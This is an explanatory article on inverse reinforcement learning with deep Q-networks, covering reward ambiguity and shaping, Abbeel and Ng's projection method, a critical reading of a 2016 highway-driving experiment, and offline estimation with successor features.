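# Deep inverse reinforcement learning with Q-networks: recovering rewards in large state spaces

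## Inverse reinforcement learning and the cost of its inner loop

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A designer supplies the reward function, which assigns each situation or action a number, with higher numbers for better ones. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from recorded behaviour, such as a person's driving, and searches for a reward function that would explain it. The person, animal or program whose behaviour was recorded is called the expert, and most methods assume that the expert acts well under a reward function that nobody has written down.

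Writing a reward by hand is difficult. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway. A designer can reward every move that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic, but this leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind, which both need further tuning. Copying the driver's actions avoids this problem, but the resulting policy, a rule for which action to take in which state, can become useless after a small change in the surroundings, while the reward behind it often still applies. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the field its first algorithms. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, quote their argument that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable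 definition of the task".

The early algorithms work on small problems, but they need a lot of computation because they solve a complete reinforcement-learning problem every time they update the estimated reward. In 2016 researchers used a deep Q-network, a neural network first built to play video games, for that step. Other work has shortened the step or eliminated it.

### A driving problem with two states

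The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

Suppose a car is always in one of two states, with the lane ahead either open or blocked by a slower car. The driver can stay in the lane or change lanes. For simplicity, assume that changing lanes always switches the state and staying in the lane always preserves it. A step earns a reward of 1 if it begins on open road and 0 if it begins behind the slower car. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

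The Q-function of a policy gives, for each state and action, the expected discounted reward from taking that action once and following the policy afterwards. The optimal Q-function, Q*, assumes the best possible policy afterwards, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ ranges over the actions available there, and E is the average over possible next states. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. A good driver in the example keeps an open lane and leaves a blocked one. Staying on open road forever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Escaping from behind the slow car is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so leaving the open lane for one step is worth 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. Sitting behind the slow car for one more step is worth 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. These four values determine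 the best policy, which is to pick the action with the larger value in each state.

A computer can find them by value iteration, which fills a table with zeros and then repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to every entry. Each sweep multiplies the remaining error by 0.9, so about 44 sweeps bring the values to within roughly one per cent. This takes very little computation for a table of four entries.

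### Solving, comparing, revising

The inverse problem is to find the reward r, given the rest of the decision process and the expert's behaviour. Ng and Russell treated three versions: a finite set of states with the expert's whole policy known, a possibly infinite set of states with a reward linear in chosen features, and the more realistic case in which the only evidence is a finite set of trajectories, or recorded sequences of states and actions.

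Many later methods follow a template that Arora and Doshi set out step by step. The algorithm guesses a reward, solves the decision process for that reward to get a policy, and compares the policy's behaviour with the expert's. It then revises the reward to shrink the difference and solves again, repeating until the difference is small enough. In the driving example, a bad first guess might put the reward of 1 on the blocked state. The resulting policy is to pull in behind the slow car and stay there. The expert's recordings show open road, so the revision moves reward from the blocked state to the open one. Solving again yields the expert's own policy, and the search ends.

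Swamy and colleagues call the repeated revision of the reward the outer loop and the reinforcement learning done for each guess at the reward the inner loop. Methods differ in how many revisions they need, but Arora and Doshi find that the inner loop, which solves the decision process, takes most of the time in each one. Many early methods also needed exact transition probabilities. Zhu and Zhao (2021) point out in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* that this requirement rules out much of real robotics.

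### One behaviour, many rewards

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, so it fits any recording. This problem is worse than the amount of computation required, and more computing power cannot solve it. Ng and Russell called it degeneracy and proposed choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the expert's policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. A linear program can do this efficiently by maximising the gap in value between the best and second-best actions, summed over states, while favouring small rewards.

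That disposes of the zero reward, whose gaps are all zero. It does much less against reward shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace r by

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs: each step adds γΦ of the state it reaches, and the next step, one discount later, subtracts the same amount. Over an endless drive only −Φ of the starting state survives. Every policy that starts there gains or loses the same constant, so their ranking cannot change. Setting Φ to 0 for the open state and 5 for the blocked one gives this:

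| State and action | Original reward | Shaped reward | Q* under original | Q* under shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, keep lane | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Open, change lane | 1 | 5.5 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Blocked, keep lane | 0 | −0.5 | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| Blocked, change lane | 0 | −5 | 9 | 4 |

The shaped reward gives 5.5 points for pulling in behind a slow car and subtracts 5 for pulling out again. It leads to the same best policy as the original reward, and the gap in value between the two actions is 0.9 in each state under both. Read as a list of preferences, though, the shaped reward would suggest that the driver likes tailgating. If the linear program searched over rewards of this form, only its penalty on large rewards would distinguish the shaped reward from the original.

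Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping always preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, it is the only change guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the decision process. When the process is known, other changes can also preserve the optimal policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe all the rewards that do so. Each state can be assigned any value, and the reward can be any under which the expert's actions exactly attain those values and every other action falls short by any positive amount.

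An expert who sometimes errs reveals more about the reward than one who never does. Suppose the driver picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q*), an assumption that methods with neural-network rewards adopt in a modified, "soft" form. If the Q* values of two actions differ by 0.9, the driver picks the better one 71 per cent of the time. Doubling the reward would double this gap and raise the figure to 86 per cent, so the frequency of mistakes reveals the scale of the reward. It does not reveal the shaping, because the shaped reward has the same gaps. Skalse and colleagues prove that such an expert's behaviour leaves shaping undetermined, along with a smaller ambiguity in how reward is distributed among an action's possible outcomes when its average is fixed.

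Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that, for experts with this kind of randomness, demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity left by one set of demonstrations. The table shows why, even for a perfect expert. If the driver becomes less patient, with γ at 0.5 instead of 0.9, the best policy under the original reward stays the same. Under the shaped reward, with the table's values unchanged, the best policy is now to pull in behind the slow car and stay there.

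In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) state that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward, but prove that its policy performs close to the expert's under that reward. This is enough for imitation in the same environment, but it guarantees nothing to someone who wants to interpret the reward or reuse it where the discount factor or the traffic differs.

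### Why a table of values fails

Describing a road takes far more states than the two used to show the ambiguity. *Learning to Drive using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Deep Q-Networks* (Sharifzadeh, Chiotellis and colleagues, 2016) simulates a car with three steering actions and 13 distance sensors, each with 16 possible readings. That gives 16^13 = 2^52, or about 4.5 × 10^15, states. A table with a four-byte entry for each action in each state would take up about 54 petabytes, and adding one more sensor of the same kind would multiply that by 16.

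Filling the table by value iteration would then take about 19 years, assuming the 44 sweeps of the small example and a billion updates a second. That is the time for one pass through the inner loop. Each time the outer loop changes the reward, the old values no longer hold and value iteration has to run again.

The count is too high in practice, because most of those sensor combinations could never occur on a real road. A program could store only the states it encounters, but it would have to learn each one from scratch, even if it differed from a familiar state by one notch on one sensor. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the tabular approach "totally impractical" because it estimates every value separately, without generalisation.

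### Q-learning and the deep Q-network

Value iteration also needs the transition probabilities. Q-learning, from Christopher Watkins's 1989 thesis, replaces them with experience. The agent takes action a in state s, observes the reward r and the next state s′, and moves one table entry part of the way towards what it has just seen:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

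The learning rate α sets how far each update moves an entry towards its target. With α at 0.5 and a table full of zeros, a first step along the open lane moves that entry from 0 to 0.5. On a second such step, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45 and the entry moves to 0.975. Further steps move it towards 10. The formula uses the maximum value among the next actions, even if the agent takes a different action, so the agent can learn about the best policy while following another. It usually takes the action that currently looks best, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one.

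A deep Q-network (DQN) keeps this rule and drops the table. A neural network with weights θ takes the state as input and returns one value per action. Training adjusts θ to reduce the squared gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation, averaged over sampled transitions:

L(θ) = E[ ( r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) )² ]

A Q-network gives similar values to states it represents similarly, so what it learns from one state carries over to others like it. Mnih and colleagues trained Q-networks on raw screen images from seven Atari games, using the same settings for every game. The networks outperformed all earlier learning methods on six of the games and a human expert on three.

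People had tried combining neural networks with Q-learning before, but the combination had a reputation for diverging. One cause is that consecutive moments of driving are nearly identical, while the usual training methods for neural networks assume independent samples. Another is that the data depend on the current weights. If the weights favour steering left, the agent collects data mostly from the left side of the road, and a small change in the weights can then shift the data to the right. Mnih and colleagues addressed these problems with a replay buffer, which stores past transitions (the latest million frames in their experiments). Each training step draws a small random batch from the buffer. Random draws break up the correlations and average over many past versions of the agent's behaviour, and each transition can be used in many updates. This works only because Q-learning can use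 data from an older policy.

The other cause is in the loss. Changing one entry in a table leaves the rest alone, but raising Q(s, a) in a network usually also shifts the values of s′, which the target depends on. Suppose the network's value for s′ is always twice its value for s, with no reward and γ at 0.9. If the value of s is 1, the target is 1.8. Once training has moved the value to 1.8, the target is 3.24. The 2013 algorithm computed its targets with the current weights. The version Mnih and colleagues published in 2015 used a target network, an older copy of the weights, written θ⁻ above. Zhu and Zhao describe holding the copy fixed for a set number of updates, then refreshing it from the main network. Between refreshes, the network fits a fixed target, which is an ordinary regression problem. This steadies training but does not guarantee convergence, since the values in the example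 would start rising again after each refresh.

When an inverse reinforcement learning method revises its reward function, the program has to recompute the reward r in each stored transition. The record that action a led from state s to s′ is still valid, because the environment has not changed.

### What "large state space" covers

Sharifzadeh and colleagues cite the difficulty of the reinforcement-learning step as a main reason earlier inverse methods kept to small state spaces. That is fair, but the phrase "large state space" covers three different difficulties, and a DQN directly addresses one of them.

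A Q-network with 60,000 weights needs 240 kilobytes of storage, compared with 54 petabytes for the table. It gives a value for every one of the 2^52 states, but those values may be inaccurate.

Finding good behaviour can be hard even when the table is small enough to store easily. A road with 20 junctions and three exits at each needs a table of only 60 entries. If only one exit at each junction is right and every wrong turn leads back to the start, a driver who picks exits at random gets through about once in 3.5 billion attempts, and has no reward to learn from until then. A program that kept track of the exits it had tried would get through this road quickly, but such record-keeping doesn't help in the worst case that Swamy and colleagues construct. There, a standard inverse method needs a number of interactions exponential in the length of the task just to bring the gap between its score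 and the expert's down to half the best achievable value. They point out that imitating an expert ought to be easier than learning from scratch, yet the two-loop procedure requires learning from scratch many times. Starting the learner from states the expert visits in the demonstrations reduces the number of interactions needed in each round to a polynomial in the length of the task.

The remaining difficulty is that demonstrations cover only a small part of a large state space, so they leave the reward elsewhere largely undetermined. A perfect inner loop would not change this. Suppose the expert in the two-state example starts on open road and stays there, so that the recordings never show the blocked state. Any reward below 1 for that state fits the recordings, whether 0.99 or −1,000. A higher reward also fits if moving into the blocked state carries a large enough penalty. Skalse and colleagues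 prove that, in general, the reward in states the expert never visits is effectively unconstrained, except that the rewards for transitions into those states must not make leaving the expert's path worthwhile.

*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) examines how many samples of the expert's choices a learner needs to estimate the whole set of rewards that fit. Even when the expert is deterministic, the learner can query it in any state, and both rewards and transitions are linear in known features, the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of states. For the 13 sensors, that means something like 10^15 queries. Practical methods avoid this bound by estimating a single reward and making assumptions about its values in unvisited states. For example, if they assume the reward is a weighted sum of features such as the distance to the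 nearest car, they apply the weights learned on visited states everywhere else, which may be wrong.

Lazzati and colleagues propose the easier problem of estimating how far the expert falls short of the best possible score under a given candidate reward. Under the same linear assumptions, the amount of data needed no longer depends on the number of states, but the result is less informative. In their example, an expert values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and a bad vegetable soup at −1, and so always eats the muffin. One candidate reward puts the cake ahead of the muffin by 0.01 and keeps the soup at −1. Another puts the soup ahead of the muffin by 0.01 and the cake at −1. The expert falls short by 0.01 under each, so the expert's choices cannot distinguish the two candidates.

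## Putting a deep Q-network inside the projection algorithm

Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, so it has one unknown per feature instead of one per state. Sharifzadeh and colleagues kept the simpler of the algorithm's two versions, the projection method, and changed only the step that solves the decision process, for which they used a DQN.

### Rewards as weighted features

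The designer describes each state s by a feature vector φ(s), a list of k numbers between 0 and 1. One number might record whether the car is in the right lane, another whether it has just hit something. The reward is

R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

The features are known and the weights w are not. Since the weights stay the same at every step, they can come out of the sum over time, and the expected total reward of a policy π becomes w · μ(π), where

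μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

This vector is the policy's feature expectation. It records how much of each feature the policy collects, with later steps discounted, and doesn't depend on the weights.

Suppose a learner finds a policy whose feature expectation lies within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. A dot product never exceeds the product of the two vectors' lengths, so for any weight vector of length 1 or less, including the expert's true weights, the two policies' total rewards differ by at most ε. The learner can therefore do nearly as well as the expert without knowing those weights. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents the goal as matching feature expectations rather than recovering the true weights.

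To estimate μ_E, a program adds up the discounted features along each demonstration and averages the totals over all demonstrations. Recordings end, but discounting keeps the contribution of the missing later steps small. With γ at 0.9, cutting each drive off after 44 steps changes no feature's total by more than 0.1.

### A worked example with three lanes

In a simple example, a driver on a three-lane road picks a lane at every step, including the first. One feature is 1 in the left lane and 0 elsewhere, and the other is 1 in the right lane and 0 elsewhere. With γ at 0.8, always staying left gives the feature expectation (5, 0), because 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. Always staying right gives (0, 5), and always staying in the middle gives (0, 0). Every other policy gives a weighted average of these three points, so the attainable points fill the triangle between them. The expert's drives average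 (3, 2), so the expert spends three fifths of the discounted time in the left lane, two fifths in the right and none in the middle.

The projection method keeps track of μ̄, the feature expectation of the best mixture of policies found so far. In each round it sets the reward weights to μ_E − μ̄, where μ_E is the expert's feature expectation, so the learner earns reward for features that the expert accumulates more of than the mixture does. It solves the decision process for that reward, then moves μ̄ along the line towards the new policy's feature expectation, stopping at the point closest to μ_E.

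Suppose the learner starts with the middle-lane policy, at (0, 0). The first weights are (3, 2), so each step gives a reward of 3 in the left lane and 2 in the right. Staying left gives a total reward of 15 and staying right gives 10, so the solver returns the left-lane policy. On the line from (0, 0) to (5, 0), the closest point to the expert is (3, 0). The learner can reach it by choosing a policy at random before each drive, left-lane 60 per cent of the time and middle-lane the rest. The remaining difference is (0, 2), which rewards only the right lane, so the next policy stays right.

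| Round | Running mixture μ̄ | Weights μ_E − μ̄ | Distance to expert | Best policy for these weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (3, 2) | 3.61 | Always left |
| 2 | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | 2.00 | Always right |
| 3 | (2.12, 1.47) | (0.88, 0.53) | 1.03 | Always left |
| 4 | (2.60, 1.22) | (0.40, 0.78) | 0.87 | Always right |

Progress then slows. The solver keeps alternating between the two outer lanes and takes nearly 300 rounds to bring the distance down to 0.1. This is because the starting policy uses the middle lane, which the expert never does. That policy still accounts for 28 per cent of the drives in the third row, and each later round only reduces that share.

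Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) explain why this happens in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*. The projection method is a case of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 procedure for minimising a convex function over a set by solving a series of linear problems. Here each linear problem is a reinforcement-learning problem. The fast convergence results for Frank–Wolfe need a target in the interior of the attainable set, but an expert who is optimal for some reward sits on its edge, as (3, 2) does. They remedy this by allowing "away steps", which take weight off a policy that is keeping the mixture away from the expert. In the example, an away step after round 3 removes the middle-lane policy and cuts the distance from 1.03 to 0.07, and one more step reaches the expert exactly.

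Abbeel and Ng's other version, the max-margin method, avoids the problem by keeping every policy found so far and computing the closest point among all their mixtures, which requires a quadratic program. In the example, it matches the expert after two solves, once it has found both outer lanes. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) identifies this version with a "fully corrective" form of Frank–Wolfe that has a better theoretical rate, and says Abbeel and Ng saw the improvement in practice. But Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper reports that the two versions converged at similar speeds on a 128-by-128 grid, with the projection method slightly ahead.

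Abbeel and Ng offered the projection method as the simpler option because it needs no quadratic-program solver. Avoiding the solver is reasonable when the decision process is small. But when each round means training a neural network, solving a quadratic program over a handful of policies takes little compute by comparison, so it makes more sense to reduce the number of rounds.

### What the guarantee covers

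Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions get within ε of the expert after a number of rounds that grows, up to a logarithmic factor, as k/((1−γ)²ε²). This bound doesn't depend on the number of states, which instead affects how much work the solver must do in each round. The simplest form of the proof assumes that the solver is exact.

The guarantee applies to the mixture, which chooses among the policies at random. Without the random choice, the guarantee is that at least one of the policies found does as well as the expert, to within ε, under the expert's true reward. We can't identify which one because that reward is unknown. Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer look at the policies and pick one, as they did in their driving tests.

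The last weight vector has no such guarantee. The expert in the example is optimal only if the left and right lanes have exactly the same reward and the middle lane's reward is no higher. The weights in the third row are 0.88 for the left lane and 0.53 for the right, and those in the fourth row favor the right lane. Stopping at round 3 and training a new policy on (0.88, 0.53) would produce a car that always stays in the left lane. Its feature expectation is (5, 0), which is 2.83 from the expert's, while the mixture from the same round is 1.03 away. With more rounds the two weights get closer but never become equal, so a policy trained on them still stays in one lane.

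The weights also measure what remains to be matched, so they shrink as the match improves. If the expert had averaged (2, 0), a single round would have matched that perfectly and the next weight vector would have been (0, 0), which gives zero reward everywhere and so fits any behaviour. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a forum post, offers a better interpretation of the weights. It describes the "reward" as a classifier that separates the expert from every policy the learner has tried so far, and the next policy is trained to fall on the expert's side.

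All of this assumes that some policy can produce the expert's feature expectation. Pechi, Shih and Sun broke this assumption in *Better Gaming*, a student report, when they trained a toy car with eight features, one of which is 1 when the car bumps into an obstacle and 0 otherwise. They had a demonstration of a car that crashes on purpose, with a total of 1,553.8 on the bump feature. To get a careful car without recording a new demonstration, they changed the sign and gave the algorithm a target of −1,553.8. After 18 rounds it had not converged, and the car still hit things, even though the weight on bumping had turned negative. Pechi and colleagues attribute this to interactions between features in a complex environment, but a simpler explanation is that a count of bumps cannot be negative, so every policy and every mixture stays at least 1,553.8 away from the target and the stopping condition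 can never hold.

### The DQN version, line by line

Sharifzadeh and colleagues set out their procedure in seven steps:

1. Initialise the DQN with random weights, choose any policy π⁽⁰⁾ and estimate its feature expectation μ⁽⁰⁾. Set μ̄ = μ⁽⁰⁾ and w = μ_E − μ⁽⁰⁾.
2. Given the newest policy's feature expectation μ, replace μ̄ by μ̄ + α(μ − μ̄), where α = (μ − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ − μ̄‖².
3. Set w = μ_E − μ̄ and let t be the length of w.
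4. If t ≤ ε, stop.
5. Update the DQN using the reward w · φ(s), and take the policy that picks the action with the highest Q-value.
6. Compute or estimate the feature expectation of this policy.
7. Go back to step 2.

The algorithm as printed will get stuck in the first round, because step 2 needs the feature expectation of a policy trained on the first weights, and no earlier step trains one. Steps 5 and 6 have to run once before the loop starts, as they do in Abbeel and Ng's original algorithm.

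Step 2 is the projection from the lane example. The fraction α sets how far to move towards the new policy, and it must lie between 0 and 1 for the result to be a mixture that someone could drive. Zahavy and colleagues point out that α is guaranteed to lie in this range only when μ_E is exact. An estimate from a few drives can fall outside the attainable set, for instance if the expert met unusually light traffic. They therefore clip α to the range from 0 to 1, which the 2016 listing does not do. A DQN adds another reason to clip. Unlike an exact solver, a badly trained DQN can return a policy that scores lower under w than the current mixture. Without clipping, α would then be negative, and μ̄ would move to a point that may not belong to any policy.

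A DQN changes only step 5. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025), which restates the 2004 algorithm before adapting it, allows any reinforcement-learning algorithm in this step. The DQN trains as usual, with w · φ(s) as the reward r, recomputed for stored transitions whenever w changes. This reward is linear in the features, but the Q-function usually isn't. For example, whether an obstacle 20 metres ahead matters depends on whether the next lane is free, and the network's hidden layers can represent that dependence. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still describes deep Q-learning in the same form.

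The listing initialises the network once, in step 1, and afterwards only "updates" it, so each round apparently continues from the previous round's network. This saves training time when the new weights resemble the old ones, which they do not in the lane example. It also overwrites the earlier policies, so a program that uses the mixture has to save a copy of the network after every round, together with its share. Each copy takes only about 240 kilobytes. Zahavy and colleagues cite a way to merge a mixture into one policy that randomises at each step, but the coin toss is easier with 2^52 states because merging requires the frequency with which each component takes each action in each state.

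Abbeel and Ng write that the extension to approximate solvers "offers no special difficulties". Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, warn that methods of this kind can perform significantly worse when the inner problems are not solved to optimality. These statements are compatible. A solver with a small, known error adds a small, known amount to ε, but a DQN has no known error bound, so Abbeel and Ng's 2004 guarantee doesn't carry over to it. A poorly trained network also distorts the weights of the next round.

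Step 6 can take more simulation than the training does. In a highway test with an ordinary table-based Q-learner, Zahavy and colleagues gave the learner 1,000 training steps per round. To estimate the resulting feature expectation, they then simulated 1,000 drives of 40 steps each, which is 40 times as many steps.

### The 2016 driving experiment

Sharifzadeh and colleagues wrote a three-lane highway simulator in Python, with at most two other cars in front of the agent. The agent's car follows a standard single-track model of vehicle motion and drives at a constant speed. At each step it steers straight ahead, 15 degrees to the left or 15 degrees to the right. The actions in Abbeel and Ng's simulator were whole manoeuvres, such as steering smoothly into a particular lane, so the newer task involves finer control.

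The car's 13 distance sensors reach 64 per cent of the length of the simulated environment. Each sensor's reading falls into one of 16 bins, and a sensor that detects nothing gives its maximum reading. Each bin of each sensor has its own binary feature, which is 1 when the reading falls in that bin. This makes 208 features, of which 13 are 1 at any moment. The network takes these features as input and has two hidden layers of 160 units each and three outputs, one Q-value per steering action.

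The expert data consisted of 90 demonstrations. The algorithm ran for six outer rounds of 3,000 inner iterations each, after which the results were, in the paper's word, "satisfactory". Even if the network had seen a new state in each of these 18,000 iterations, it would have seen only about one in 250 billion of the possible states, so any good performance on the rest comes from generalising.

For the final test, they trained the DQN on the last weights and used it to drive the car. The car avoided the walls and the other cars in every scenario, and kept to its lane except when going around an obstacle. Its jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes and a common measure of passenger comfort, was close to the expert's. Pictures of four scenarios show the planned path after one, four and six rounds.

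The feature expectations agree less well. The paper prints the gaps between expert and agent for seven sensors and the eight nearest distance bins of each. The largest gap is 0.209. If the numbers are shares of driving time, the share of time the agent had an obstacle in that band differed from the expert's by about 21 percentage points. Twelve of the 56 gaps exceed 0.1, and all twelve belong to the four sensors that point furthest to the side. No gap exceeds 0.006 for the sensor that faces straight ahead, but this is weak evidence of imitation, because any car that avoids collisions, including the expert's, seldom has anything close in front of it. The algorithm is supposed to reduce the Euclidean distance between the two sets of feature expectations. The printed gaps alone give a distance of 0.59, and the other 152 features could only add to that. The paper gives neither the discount factor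 nor the threshold ε, so it is hard to say whether the algorithm had converged or had just stopped after six rounds.

The final test also used a single policy, trained on the last weights, rather than a mixture, and the theory doesn't cover that case. In the lane example, that choice increases the distance from 1.03 to 2.83. Here it doesn't seem to have reduced safety, but it may account for some of the gaps at the sides.

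### Reading the sensor weights

Most of the evidence for the recovered reward is a plot of the weights for seven sensors. For the sensor facing ahead, the weight rises with distance, so open road is worth more than an obstacle. At wider angles, the weights peak at shorter distances. Sharifzadeh and colleagues observe that the preferred readings form an ellipse around the car, which is roughly what a car in the middle of clear space would measure. The side-facing sensor has its highest weight at the shortest distance, when the car is right beside the highway wall, and its weight drops sharply just beyond that distance. They interpret the peak as the expert's preference and the drop as a dislike of driving between lanes.

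This is a plausible reading, and the binary features make it possible. If each sensor had supplied its distance as a single number, a linear reward could only have treated more distance as always better or always worse. With 16 separate weights for each sensor, the reward can rise, peak and fall again. It still cannot depend on combinations of sensors. For example, a driver may not mind a car close on the right unless there is also one close on the left, and no sum of 13 separate curves can express that preference. Abbeel and Ng note that a feature for every state and action would remove these limits, but their bounds on the number of rounds and demonstrations both grow with the number of features. When the features can only approximate the true reward, the loss in performance is at most proportional to the largest error in the approximation.

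The weights may not reflect the expert's preferences, because each is the expert's total on a feature minus the current mixture's. Every sensor has exactly one active bin at a time, so its 16 totals add up to the same number for both, and its 16 weights must add up to zero. A positive weight means that the expert spent more time at that distance than the mixture did, whether or not the expert liked being there. If the demonstrations happened to start beside the wall, the weight on short side distances would rise in the same way. The paper also reports a weight of 0 for distances that neither the expert nor the agent ever encountered, which ranks them above every distance with a negative weight.

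### How much the experiment shows

The experiment shows that the combination can produce a competent driver in a state space too large for a table. The evidence that it recovered the expert's reward is much weaker. Sharifzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward behind the human demonstrations was unknown, so they could not compare the learned weights with it. An artificial expert with a known reward would have made the comparison possible. Abbeel and Ng used such an expert in their grid experiments. They generated a random reward, computed the optimal policy for it and measured what fraction of the expert's score the learner obtained.

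The experiment also didn't compare the method with any other. A network trained to copy the steering in the 90 demonstrations, or a DQN with a handwritten penalty for crashing, might also have avoided every collision. In a task with a constant speed, three lanes and two other cars, a perfect record is hard to interpret without knowing how often a simpler approach fails.

Ninety demonstrations are far fewer than Abbeel and Ng's bound requires. With 208 features, it calls for about 375,000 to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, a total reward that falls short of the expert's by no more than a tenth of the maximum. But the bound describes a worst case, and Abbeel and Ng's own driving tests worked with a single two-minute drive per driving style. The small number is therefore no reason to dismiss the result, though the support for it comes from the simulation and not the theorem.

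Those older tests were more informative about whether the weights depend on the demonstrator. Either Abbeel or Ng drove in five styles, including a "nice" one that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. With 15 features and 30 rounds, the algorithm imitated each style. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for the nice driver and +0.234 for the nasty one, and this change of sign is decent evidence that the weights do depend on the demonstrator. The 2016 experiment had only one style of driving, and weights that favour open space ahead are what almost any sensible driver would produce.

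### Was it the first?

Sharifzadeh and colleagues wrote in 2016 that, to the best of their knowledge, no inverse reinforcement learning method had used a DQN before. The obvious candidate for an earlier one is *Deep Apprenticeship Learning for Playing Video Games* (Bogdanovic, Markovikj and colleagues, 2015), but it doesn't contradict the claim because its method recovers no reward. Bogdanovic, Markovikj and colleagues took the kind of network that Mnih and colleagues had used for Atari games and trained it to predict which button a player pressed, using 500,000 examples of a person playing Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. Their diagram labels the outputs as Q-values, but the network is trained as a classifier, without a Bellman equation. It scored 17 points, a good result for imitation, against 32 for a human and 11 for an older reinforcement learning method that had access to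 the score.

Earlier work had already used neural networks in inverse reinforcement learning and handled large state spaces. *Neural inverse reinforcement learning in autonomous navigation* (Xia and El Kamel, 2016) used a neural network to generalise from demonstrations of robot navigation. In May 2016, about half a year before the DQN paper appeared at a December workshop, Ho and colleagues replaced the repeated solves with small gradient steps that improved a policy directly. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) reports that they trained large neural-network policies this way, with linear reward functions and hundreds of observation dimensions.

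The remaining novelty is fairly narrow, the use of a DQN as the inner loop of an inverse reinforcement learning method. Researchers still combine the two, at least in work on driving. *Inverse RL Scene Dynamics Learning for Nonlinear Predictive Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) trains a DQN as part of an inverse reinforcement learning procedure, also because the state space is too large for a table.

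## Estimating the learner's behaviour without a simulator

Each round of the projection algorithm requires the feature expectation of the newly trained policy. With a simulator, the algorithm can estimate it by averaging over trial drives, or rollouts, just as it averages over the expert's demonstrations. Rollouts work for any policy, and quadrupling their number halves the typical error. But they require a simulator or permission to try the policy in the real world.

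A hospital usually has records of what doctors did but no simulator, and nobody would let a half-trained policy treat patients to find out which features it collects. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) lists other examples, such as economists studying how workers choose between job offers. In this offline, or batch, setting, the expert's feature expectation is as easy to compute as it is with a simulator. The learner's has to be estimated from the same records, which contain no examples of the learner's behaviour.

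A program could learn a simulator from the records and run the rollouts in it. Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar (2020), in *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching*, advise against this for anything beyond small or discrete problems. Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, estimate the feature expectation directly, with a network trained much like a DQN.

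### Successor features

For a fixed policy π, let μ(s, a) be the discounted sum of features that the agent expects to collect by taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. These sums are the policy's successor features. Averaging them over the starting states, with π choosing the first action, gives the feature expectation μ(π) that the projection algorithm needs. They satisfy an equation of the same form as the one for Q-values:

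μ(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ · E[ μ(s′, a′) ], with a′ chosen by π

The feature vector φ takes the place of the reward. The deep successor feature network (DSFN) of Lee and colleagues has one output per feature, and training moves its outputs for each recorded step towards the right-hand side of this equation. At the last step of a recording, the target is just φ(s, a).

In the earlier three-lane road example, let γ be 0.8, with one feature for the left lane and one for the right. The expert's records include a move from the middle lane to the left, which has features (1, 0). From the left lane, the policy under evaluation stays with probability 0.75 and otherwise moves right. The network currently gives (3, 1) for staying and (1, 3) for moving right, so the weighted average is (2.5, 1.5) and the target is (1, 0) + 0.8 × (2.5, 1.5) = (3, 1.2). If the network's output for the recorded step was (2,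 1), an update halfway to the target changes it to (2.5, 1.1).

Under the reward weights (3, 2), the DSFN's target (3, 1.2) is worth 11.4. For the same step, a DQN would use the larger of the two next actions' values, 11 and 9, which gives 3 + 0.8 × 11 = 11.8. The DSFN evaluates the policy as it is, including its moves to the right, while a DQN is trained to find a better one. The method needs both networks in every round.

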